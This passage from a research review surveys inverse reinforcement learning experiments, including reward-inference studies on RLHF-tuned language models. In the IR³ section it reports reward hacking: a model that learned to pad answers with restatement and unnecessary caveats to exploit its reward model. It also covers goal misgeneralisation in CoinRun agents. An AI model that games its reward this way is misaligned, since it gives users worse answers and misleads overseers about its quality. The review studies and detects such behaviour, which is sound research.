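In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) followed the AIRL procedure on six tasks from Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym. They reused Pendulum, Ant and HalfCheetah from the AIRL benchmark and added Acrobot, LunarLander and MountainCar. They trained the experts with PPO, except on MountainCar, where they used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and picks the best. Their harder test was heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker, where the demonstrations were over a million state-action pairs from online games between people, including professionals.

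Hybrid-AIRL adds supervised learning to both of AIRL's networks. The policy's loss includes a behavioural-cloning term with weight α. The discriminator's loss becomes

(1 − β) × adversarial loss + β × E_expert[ (f(s, a) − r(s, a))² ],

where f is the learned reward and r the true one. The method also adds noise to the policy's actions before the discriminator sees them, so that it keeps encountering bad moves after the policy has become good.

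Hybrid-AIRL's β term departs from the usual experiment by fitting the learned reward directly to the true reward of the expert's actions. Silue and colleagues set β to zero where the true reward is unavailable. On MountainCar, a β of about 0.25 improved the learned reward. Hybrid-AIRL learned faster and more steadily than AIRL on the Gymnasium tasks, but some of this advantage may come from access to the true reward, which AIRL never received. This does not affect the poker comparison, where β was zero.

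Silue and colleagues also tested the learned reward further than the 2018 benchmark did. After IRL finished, they trained new agents on that reward alone and measured their true return. In MountainCar, the car has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb the hill. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right, and the agent trained on it never learned to rock. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favoured different actions in different parts of the valley, and the new agent reproduced the expert's strategy.

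In poker, agents trained on each learned reward played against a DQN trained on the actual winnings. The agent trained on AIRL's reward lost an average of 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, while the one trained on Hybrid-AIRL's reward won an average of 96. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin.

AIRL eventually learned effective policies from RL-trained experts on Gymnasium but collapsed in poker, where it learned from human data. The experiment cannot show whether the human data caused the collapse, because the task changed along with the demonstrator. Poker hides the opponent's cards and gives a reward only at the end of a hand. The recordings also omit the cards of anyone who folded, so the learner could not study folding at all. To separate these causes, Silue and colleagues would have needed a trained poker agent as a second expert.

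Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to computing the expert directly, as the early grid-world studies had. Their expert is the exact soft-optimal policy for the true reward, recalculated for each environment. The learner chooses the environment for the next demonstration, aiming for a reward that works in all of them. In sets of 100 random mazes, a learner that chose actively from the start did as well with 20 trajectories as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100.

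They also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen environments, after training on a varied set of ten. The worst-case loss of value was 0.13 for active selection, 0.20 for taking environments in turn, and 0.96 for GAIL, which learned from a single environment.

A computed expert suits this study because it matches the theory's assumption of a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known level of randomness, and because training a separate deep-RL agent for each of 100 mazes would be laborious. But Villin and colleagues motivate the work by the cost of skilled human operators, and one of their findings may depend on the expert being artificial. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open but unsolvable maze, a soft-optimal expert moves at random, which reveals that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. A person might instead look for a way through,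 or give up and stand still. Their theory allows for imperfect experts, but with an extra error that grows with the imperfection.

### Language models tuned on a known reward

Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then use RL to make the language model produce responses that score highly. Like a game-playing agent, the tuned model is an RL-trained expert, and its responses can serve as demonstrations, with the reward model as the true reward.

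A reward model only approximates what people want, whereas catching blocks is the whole task in Catcher. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, that preference is part of the true reward, and a successful IRL method should recover it. In robot-control studies, the RL-trained agent stands in for a human demonstrator. Here, researchers want to understand the RL-trained model itself. They hope to learn what a model's training rewarded when they have no access to the reward model, and experiments with a known reward let them check the method first.

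Other work on IRL for language models uses data that doesn't come with a known reward function, so the learned reward can't be checked against the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews the field, emphasizing how to build reward models from human data. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a reward for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

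In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used RL-trained language models as experts. They used PPO to tune two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce non-toxic text. The reward was the negative of a toxicity classifier's score. They then applied maximum-margin IRL, which searches for a reward that ranks the expert's behaviour above the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. In their description of the method, the expert examples are non-toxic outputs from the tuned model and the alternatives are toxic outputs from the original one.

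In successful runs, the learned reward's classification of held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic matched the dataset's labels 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly more often than the true reward's did. These figures do not directly measure agreement between the learned reward and the true reward, which trained the model. The two must classify some sentences differently, since their accuracies differ.

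Joselowitz and colleagues also tuned new models on the learned reward and measured the probability of toxic output on a public set of prompts:

| Model | Before RL | Tuned on true reward | Tuned on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is more persuasive. The true reward hardly changed the larger model, so a learned reward could have a similar effect without capturing much of the true reward. In unsuccessful runs, the learned reward for the smaller model classified sentences at chance level, and tuning on it raised the toxicity probability to 16.5%.

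The training details describe batches of toxic and non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a public dataset of labelled comments, but the main text does not make clear how these relate to the models' own outputs. If the Jigsaw sentences were the demonstrations, the procedure is close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier, and its accuracy is weak evidence that anyone can infer a reward from a model's behaviour.

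The study showed that the data only loosely constrained the reward. Training produced a different reward function after each of 60 passes. Eight of these classified text about equally well but assigned quite different values, with some heavily penalising toxic text and others generously rewarding non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose among the candidates, but it also makes it harder to discover which reward was actually used to train a model.

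Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, ran a larger and cleaner test. They started from Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, and used five existing reward models in turn as the true reward. RLHF usually penalises the tuned model for drifting from the original, and the best policy under such a penalty has a known form:

π_tuned(y|x) ∝ π_original(y|x) × exp( R(x, y) / β )

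Here x is the prompt, y the response, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the β in Hybrid-AIRL). This is the maximum-entropy model again, with the original model as the starting point. If β is 1 and one response's reward is 2 higher than another's, tuning multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e², or about 7.4. The difference in reward can therefore be inferred from the change in behaviour.

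To estimate the reward, Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set that also included four responses from the original model. The network's score for each response is the learned reward. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the choice, so the method can learn only how responses to the same prompt compare. It has an advantage over IRL in robotics because the original model shows how the expert behaved before RL, so the learned reward has to account only for the change.

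The rank correlation between learned and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In 84–88% of response pairs, both rewards scored the same response higher. Beigi and colleagues then tuned new copies of the original model on the learned rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the new models' responses over the expert's in 46–49% of comparisons, close to an even split.

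They also compared the average true reward achieved by different ways of copying the expert. The original model scored 2.15 and the expert 4.55. Fine-tuning on the expert's responses, the counterpart of behavioural cloning, reached 3.78, and RL on the learned reward reached 4.41. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the expert's responses over the original's without a separate reward network, reached 4.52. Good imitation therefore did not require an explicit reward, though having one lets researchers inspect it.

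The retraining test resembles the AIRL benchmark in that the new models began from the same original model and used the same PPO settings as the expert. It therefore does not show how the learned reward would affect a different model. The correlations are stronger evidence because they compare the two rewards directly.

Beigi and colleagues used the learned reward to look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward model instead of giving better answers. They split the reward into separate features and identified those that contributed an unusually large amount to it on known examples of hacking. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including padding, restatement and unnecessary caveats. The search requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, so an auditor must already know roughly what the hacking looks like.

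## How good is the agent at the task it demonstrates?

In all these studies, an agent counts as an "expert" because it trained on the true reward, whether or not it became good at the task. A normalised score of 1 can therefore represent performance far below the best possible.

### How an expert can fall short

The agent's training may have stopped too early. On HalfCheetah, the GAIL expert's return was little more than a third of the D4RL expert's. An agent can also settle into a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. A Catcher agent might learn to leave the paddle in the middle of the screen, catch whatever falls there, and never discover that chasing the other blocks yields a higher return.

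A flaw in the reward can make the score a poor measure of how well an agent demonstrates the task. Suppose Catcher's code awarded +1 for every frame in which a block touched the paddle, instead of once per block. An agent could then learn to keep one block in contact with the paddle for as long as possible. Its return would be excellent, even though it would be a poor demonstrator of catching.

RL-trained experts also exist only for tasks that RL can solve. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, studied five simulated robot-arm tasks. They produced agent demonstrations for the two easiest, lifting a cube and moving a can, but the RL algorithm SAC could not solve the other three even after substantial tuning. People operating the arms remotely supplied demonstrations for all five. A benchmark built on RL-trained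 experts therefore leaves out the tasks where RL fails, where demonstrations would be most useful.

### T-REX: a reward from ranked failures

A weak expert's demonstrations can still be informative if researchers know which ones were better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called T-REX based on this idea. Most IRL methods infer a reward that makes the demonstrations appear near-optimal, so the learner inherits the demonstrator's failings. T-REX instead infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, and this reward may favour behaviour better than any of them.

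For HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the true reward for 64,000 simulation steps. They saved the policy after every five of its 500 training updates and recorded one 1,000-step trajectory from each saved policy. They then ranked the trajectories by true return and kept only the worst, which they grouped into two or three overlapping sets of increasing quality. The HalfCheetah sets contained the worst 9, 12 and 24 trajectories.

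T-REX trains a network that assigns a reward r̂(s) to each state, without using the demonstrator's actions. Its training data were 5,000 random pairs of 50-step clips from the ranked trajectories. If clip B comes from a higher-ranked trajectory than clip A, the network should give B the larger total reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the two totals into a probability:

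P(B is better than A) = exp( Σ_B r̂(s) ) / ( exp( Σ_A r̂(s) ) + exp( Σ_B r̂(s) ) )

loss = −Σ log P(B is better than A), summed over all the pairs

If the totals are 1 for A and 3 for B, the model gives B an 88% chance of being better, and the loss for that pair is 0.13. If the totals are reversed, the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Some labels are wrong because a good trajectory can contain 50 bad steps, but cutting a handful of recordings into clips produces thousands of training examples.

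Brown and colleagues then used PPO to train a new policy on the average output of five such networks. The table shows how far the robots travelled.

| Task and demonstration set | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | PPO on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 8.4 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
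| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the T-REX learner went between 1.4 and 4.1 times as far as the best demonstration. With the first HalfCheetah set, it nearly quadrupled the demonstrator's distance but covered less than a quarter of the distance PPO achieved on the true reward (last column). It also crawled like the early agents that gave the demonstrations, only faster. On Hopper, it came close to the PPO result with two of the three sets. On Ant, it barely moved by comparison, and with the second set it did far worse than the best demonstration.

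### What the true reward contributed to T-REX

An ordinary imitation learner gets only recordings, but T-REX also gets their ranking, which Brown and colleagues took from the true reward. Even nine trajectories yield 36 pairwise comparisons. They also tried replacing this ranking with the order in which PPO had produced the trajectories, assuming that later ones were better. The learner still beat the best demonstration with every HalfCheetah and Hopper set. With this method nobody has to rank the recordings, but the order still reflects the true reward because the agent improved by training on it.

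The robot learners also had help from the benchmark's own control penalty, which Brown and colleagues added to the learned reward. This penalty discourages large joint torques and is part of the true reward. They describe it as a standard safety assumption for robots, and they found that a policy trained on the penalty alone did not move forward. The forward motion therefore came from the learned reward. But the results don't show how T-REX would perform if the learned reward also had to discourage wasteful movements.

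### Atari games, crowd rankings and human players

The Atari experiments did not use the control penalty. For each of eight games, Brown and colleagues gave T-REX 12 full episodes from successive PPO checkpoints, and they masked the score and the number of lives so that the network could not read them. They deliberately kept the demonstrators weak. On Seaquest, they took checkpoints every 5 updates instead of every 50 because PPO learned the game so quickly.

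They also replaced the true ranking with the judgement of crowd workers, who watched pairs of episodes and chose the better one. Six workers judged each pair and the most common answer counted.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Crowd accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
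| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

The learner beat the best demonstration on seven games with the true ranking and on five with the crowd's ranking. Each score is the best of three training runs, so these results somewhat overstate T-REX's performance. In a separate test on Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. On Beam Rider, the crowd misranked 37% of pairs and the learner did slightly better than with the correct ranking, so its score can't depend closely on the ranking's accuracy.

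The same doubt applies to Q*bert, where the learned reward tracked the true return poorly, yet the learner scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. Beating the demonstrator by a wide margin is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward captures the demonstrator's goal.

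Brown and colleagues also ran T-REX on recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best human on Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It failed on Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, two maze games with several objectives. It also failed on Hero, a similar game, when given PPO demonstrations. The type of game may therefore matter more here than the type of demonstrator, though only Q*bert and Space Invaders appear in both experiments.

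### When can a learner beat its demonstrator?

A follow-up method, D-REX, needs no external ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, clone the demonstrator, run the clone with increasing amounts of random noise, and assume that more noise means worse performance. They then apply T-REX to the resulting ranking. The assumption is reasonable for a competent demonstrator but can fail for one that is stuck, because a random move may free it.

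They also proved a condition that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrator. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and the absolute weights total at most 1:

J(optimal policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

J is the expected return under the true reward, and ‖ε‖∞ is the learned reward's largest error in any state. The term ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the optimal policy and the learner. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 to the right-hand side.

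The left-hand side is the distance between the demonstrator and the best possible performance. The condition is easy to meet when the demonstrator is bad, but a nearly optimal demonstrator leaves almost no room for improvement, so outscoring an expert partly reflects how weak the expert was.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) learns from several demonstrators of unknown skill instead of assuming a single demonstrator. It assumes that a fraction α of each demonstrator's state-action pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from a suboptimal policy that all the demonstrators share. Because α differs between demonstrators, the method can separate the two policies using a classifier trained to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. This doesn't identify which policy is optimal, so an expert must label at least one pair.

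Pan and colleagues report that their learner did about as well as methods trained only on the optimal pairs, even when every demonstrator's α was between 0.05 and 0.15. But in their model, a poor demonstrator differs from an excellent one only in acting optimally less often. A demonstrator who never acts optimally, or who has bad habits the others don't share, would not fit it.

### GIRIL: beating the expert from one life

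Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020), in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, tried to outperform the expert with far less data and no ranking. They trained PPO agents on the true reward of six Atari games for 10 million steps. For each game, they then recorded a "one-life demonstration", which ends when the player first dies. The Seaquest demonstration lasted 562 steps, compared with 2,252 for a full episode.

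Their method, GIRIL, uses the recording to train a network that predicts the next frame from the current frame and the action. The learner's reward is the network's prediction error:

rₜ = λ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖²

where ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted frame, sₜ₊₁ the real one and λ a scaling weight. The learner therefore earns most where the network predicts badly, which tends to be in situations unlike the demonstration. Yu and colleagues trained it with PPO for 50 million steps, five times as long as the expert.

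| Game | Demonstration | Expert's average | GIRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 600 | 734 | 993 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 2,448 | 3,202 |
| Breakout | 305 | 346 | 427 |
| Q*bert | 8,150 | 13,442 | 42,706 |
| Seaquest | 440 | 1,899 | 2,022 |
| Kung Fu Master | 6,500 | 23,489 | 23,544 |

GIRIL beat the expert on all six games, although its lead on Kung Fu Master was only 0.2%. Its win on Seaquest depends on a different reward scaling from the one used for the other games. With the common scaling, GIRIL scored 732 on Seaquest, well below the expert.

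The experts were not always strong. Brown and colleagues list a Seaquest demonstration from an earlier study that scored 101,120, more than 50 times the GIRIL expert's average. Yu and colleagues don't report how PPO would have scored after 50 million steps of training on the true reward, so "better than the expert" may mean only "better than an agent whose training stopped at 10 million steps".

The strength of such an expert also varies between studies. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) again trained PPO agents for 10 million steps, but its Q*bert expert averaged 6,246, less than half the earlier expert's score. Its learner scored 70,566 on that game, 11.3 times its own expert's score and 5.2 times the earlier expert's.

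Zhao and colleagues' method, ILDE, combines GIRIL's reward with an imitation reward from a discriminator and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Given only a tenth of a one-life demonstration, it averaged 5.33 times the expert's score over six games. With the imitation reward alone, the learner reached 0.37 times the expert's score. Without the imitation reward, ILDE still averaged 4.71 times the expert's score and beat the expert on five games.

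Most of the gain therefore came from the two rewards for novelty, one of which depends on the demonstration only through the prediction network. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method's success is partly due to "an alignment between the extrinsic reward and seeking novelty". Atari games often show new screens to a player who survives and advances, so a learner that seeks novelty tends to score points whatever the expert intended. The gains were smaller on simulated robots, where novelty and reward are less closely related.

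### Does a half-trained agent fail like an unskilled person?

Stopping training early is an easy way to get a bad demonstrator, but that demonstrator is realistic only if it makes the mistakes a person would make.

Chess allows a direct test of whether half-trained agents make the same mistakes as weak human players, because millions of recorded games show what people of each skill level play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested eight checkpoints of Leela, a chess program that learns by playing against itself. The paper measured how often each checkpoint chose the move a human had made in the same position, for players rated from 1100 to 1900 on the website Lichess. If the mistakes were similar, the early checkpoints should have been good at predicting weak players' moves.

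Weaker checkpoints of the chess agent Leela did not play like weaker humans. The weakest checkpoint matched at most 26% of human moves, while the strongest matched up to 46%. One of the Maia networks, trained on the games of 1100-rated players, reached 51%. The Maia networks were also almost always better than Leela at predicting serious blunders. Human mistakes evidently have patterns that an agent does not reproduce as it learns to play well.

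However, the weaker checkpoints predicted players less accurately as ratings rose, although no checkpoint's accuracy varied much with rating. The weakest checkpoint was also close to random play, so it may have been worse than anyone in the data. A fairer test would first match agents and people on playing strength.

A robot manipulation study offers indirect evidence. Mandlekar and colleagues collected two mixed-quality datasets for the can task, one from SAC checkpoints and the other from six people with different levels of experience. They trained BCQ, an offline RL algorithm, and behavioural cloning on each dataset. With the agents' data, BCQ succeeded 75% of the time and cloning 65%. With the human data, cloning did better, succeeding 86% of the time compared with 63% for BCQ.

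A mixture of good and bad attempts from agents therefore can't replace a mixture from people, at least for comparing these algorithms. The reason is less certain, because the two datasets probably also differed in size and in how bad the worst attempts were, and people may base an action on earlier events as well as what they currently see. Neither study covers Atari or simulated running, but both are evidence against treating an early checkpoint as a model of an unskilled person.

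### A good score with the wrong aim

Even an agent with a nearly perfect return may be pursuing something other than the reward it trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

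Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to optimise a different reward. In another of their games, an agent rewarded for opening chests went out of its way to collect more keys than it could use.

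A count of the coins collected can hide the problem. In a later experiment, described in a paper also titled *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent was picking up coins that happened to lie in its path.

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation itself relies on a form of IRL. It asks whether a policy's trajectories look more like those of an agent pursuing some reward R or those of a policy with no goal. If they look goal-directed, Bayes' rule gives the likely rewards:

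P(R | trajectory) ∝ P(trajectory | R) × P(R)

They give the maximum-entropy model as one option for P(trajectory | R). They say the policy has misgeneralised if it looks goal-directed and its true reward is low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they do not formally define "low".

Suppose a researcher uses the CoinRun agent as the expert in an IRL experiment. On the original levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" explain its behaviour equally well. On levels with relocated coins, "move right" explains it much better, so a method that correctly inferred the agent's goal would return that. But the researcher scores the method against the true reward, which is given only for reaching coins. A new agent trained on the learned reward would run past the coins, and the researcher would count the method as a failure. A method that happened to favour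 coins would pass, despite inferring the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues did not run this experiment, but their result implies that this could happen.

The agent may not have a single aim. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates future return. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the policy went through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before it. IRL works from behaviour, so it could recover only the policy's aim.

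It is hard to detect any of this from the expert's return. Suppose the coin is out of place in 2% of levels, and an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 55.5% of those levels and in all the others. The agent would collect 99.1% of the available reward, and most experiments would be too noisy to reveal the 0.9% shortfall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that an agent with the wrong goal can be approximately optimal if situations that separate the two goals are rare enough in training.

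More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. The 2025 paper proposes changing the training objective as well. The agent would minimise its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, in the environment where that shortfall is largest, instead of maximising its average return. A level that exposes the wrong goal would then carry full weight even if it is rare.

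Researchers who use RL-trained experts could also run this test. Before recording an agent, they can move the coin, or whatever the reward depends on, and see whether the agent follows it.

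## Does an RL-trained expert behave as the algorithms assume?

An IRL method infers a reward from an expert's behaviour using a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. An expert that pursues the right goal can still mislead the method if the way it chooses actions does not fit this model. People fit the usual models poorly. RL-trained experts tend to fit them better, because RL algorithms maximise much the same quantity that the models assume an expert maximises.

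### Experts that match the model

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common behavioural models. An optimal expert always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's ordinary optimal value and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. The maximum-entropy model has the same form but uses soft values, which include future entropy.

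AIRL's derivation assumes a soft-optimal expert, and on their smallest task Fu and colleagues used soft value iteration, which computes exactly such a policy. An agent trained with SAC comes close because the algorithm includes an entropy bonus. TRPO and PPO experts fit the assumption less well because these algorithms mainly maximise return and use randomness to explore. For simulated robots, their policies usually add the same amount of noise in every state, whereas a soft-optimal expert would act more precisely where mistakes lose more reward.

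Learning a reward is easier when the expert behaves as the method assumes. If the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model is correct and the data are unlimited, a method that fits the model will learn a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. An experiment with a soft-optimal expert can therefore show that a method needs too much data or trains unstably, but not that its behavioural model is wrong for people, because the expert in the experiment follows that model.

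### Reading values from choices

Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the better one is worth 1 more than the other. In a single decision like this, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models agree. With a value gap Δ, the expert takes the better action with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)).

An IRL method observes p and solves for the gap:

inferred Δ = T × ln( p / (1 − p) ).

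The table shows what a method that assumes a temperature of 1 would infer from different demonstrators. The true gap is 1 in every row.

| Demonstrator | Takes the better action | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, temperature 1 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Nearly deterministic agent | 99% | 4.6 |
| Deterministic agent | 100% | infinite |
| Biased person | 30% | −0.85 |

With the 99% agent, the method overestimates the gap by a factor of 4.6 (ln 99 ≈ 4.6). This error may be harmless. If the agent is soft-optimal with a temperature of about 0.22, the method will overestimate every other gap by the same factor, and rescaling a reward does not change the best behaviour.

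A deterministic recording loses more information because the agent takes the better action every time, whether the gap between the actions is 0.1 or 10. The method therefore learns which action is better but not by how much. In practice, the inferred gap is finite, but its size depends on the amount of data and any limits the method places on the reward. The relative sizes of these gaps matter when someone reuses the reward where two goals conflict.

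A soft-optimal expert is an unusually informative demonstrator. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some two-action tasks a perfectly rational expert's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many rewards it has, because it takes the same action under all of them. In the same tasks, a Boltzmann-rational expert's behaviour identifies the reward exactly, because the probability that it takes that action is different for each reward.

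Approximation error also causes a mismatch. A neural network only estimates the soft values, and the policy may be unable to express them. Tucker and colleagues describe an agent that can dodge an obstacle equally well by veering left or right. A soft-optimal expert would go each way half the time. But for continuous actions, SAC normally uses a bell-shaped distribution with a single peak, so the agent is likely to settle on one side. If it settles on the left, an IRL method may infer that the left is worth more.

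The error is most serious for the biased person in the last row, where the inferred gap has the wrong sign. An agent trained on the learned reward would prefer the worse action, and more demonstrations would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the behavioural model an IRL method can tolerate. Suppose that the method assumes a model f, but the demonstrations come from a different model g. With unlimited data, the method settles on a reward R̂ for which

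f(R̂) = g(R),

where R is the true reward. In other words, the learned reward would produce the observed behaviour if f were correct. Skalse and Abate then asked when R̂ has the same optimal policies as R and, more strictly, when it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
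| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Wrong entropy weight only |

The Boltzmann model is fairly robust to misspecification by the weaker standard. An optimal agent that makes a random move 10% of the time satisfies the condition, even though its mistakes do not become rarer as they become more serious, but the person who takes the better action 30% of the time does not. Strictly, the condition also excludes a deterministic expert, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat actions the expert never takes as unlikely rather than impossible.

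None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Researchers who train their own expert avoid both problems because they set the discount factor themselves and normally train the learner in the simulator that produced the demonstrations. When the expert is a person, the discount factor is unknown, and published estimates vary widely.

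In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had supposed in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, for some true rewards the learned reward can be 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 after standardisation. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities.

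The reason involves potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The additions cancel along a trajectory, so they do not change the expert's behaviour, and an IRL method cannot detect them. But they cancel only for one value of γ. Suppose that the method assumes γ = 0.99, the correct value is 0.98, and the learned reward includes shaping with Φ = 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere. Under the correct discount factor, a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 remains each time the agent enters that state. If the true rewards are around 1, a new agent will go there again and again.

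This worst case arises only if the method selects a reward with a large shaping term. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards might rule such cases out, but the restriction would have to keep the true reward among the candidates, which is hard to guarantee when the true reward is unknown.

They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward under any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. In the two-action example, at a temperature of 1, the expert chooses the first action 50.25% of the time if the gap is 0.01 and 49.75% of the time if it is −0.01. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The expert in this example is nearly indifferent, though, and an error that small would not reverse the preference inferred from an agent that takes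 one action 99% of the time.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but identify conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the behavioural model. They checked their conclusions on simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that these results assume a single best-fitting reward, which IRL problems rarely have, and that many of them also need a technical condition that Hong and Bhatia do not show to be typical. The theory does not establish how large the errors usually are.

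### Simulated people with biases

Researchers can write a program that plans badly in a particular way and use its behaviour as the demonstrations. This keeps the advantage of a known reward without using an expert that fits the model.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, did this on random 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were myopic and planned only a few steps ahead. Others were overconfident about where their moves would take them, or discounted the future in a way that made them favor nearby rewards over larger, more distant ones. Each type had a version that always took the action it considered best and a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann rule.

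The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an agent earned by planning with the learned reward. The method assumed a fixed model of the demonstrator in the first two columns of results and learned how the demonstrator plans in the last.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Myopic | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
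| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Boltzmann (noisy optimal) | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Average of all 12 tested | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

The wrong assumption about noise hurt performance far more than the biases did. When the method assumed optimality, it did as well with the overconfident demonstrator as with the optimal one, but it failed almost completely with a Boltzmann demonstrator. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still shows where it is, so a new agent can go there and stay.

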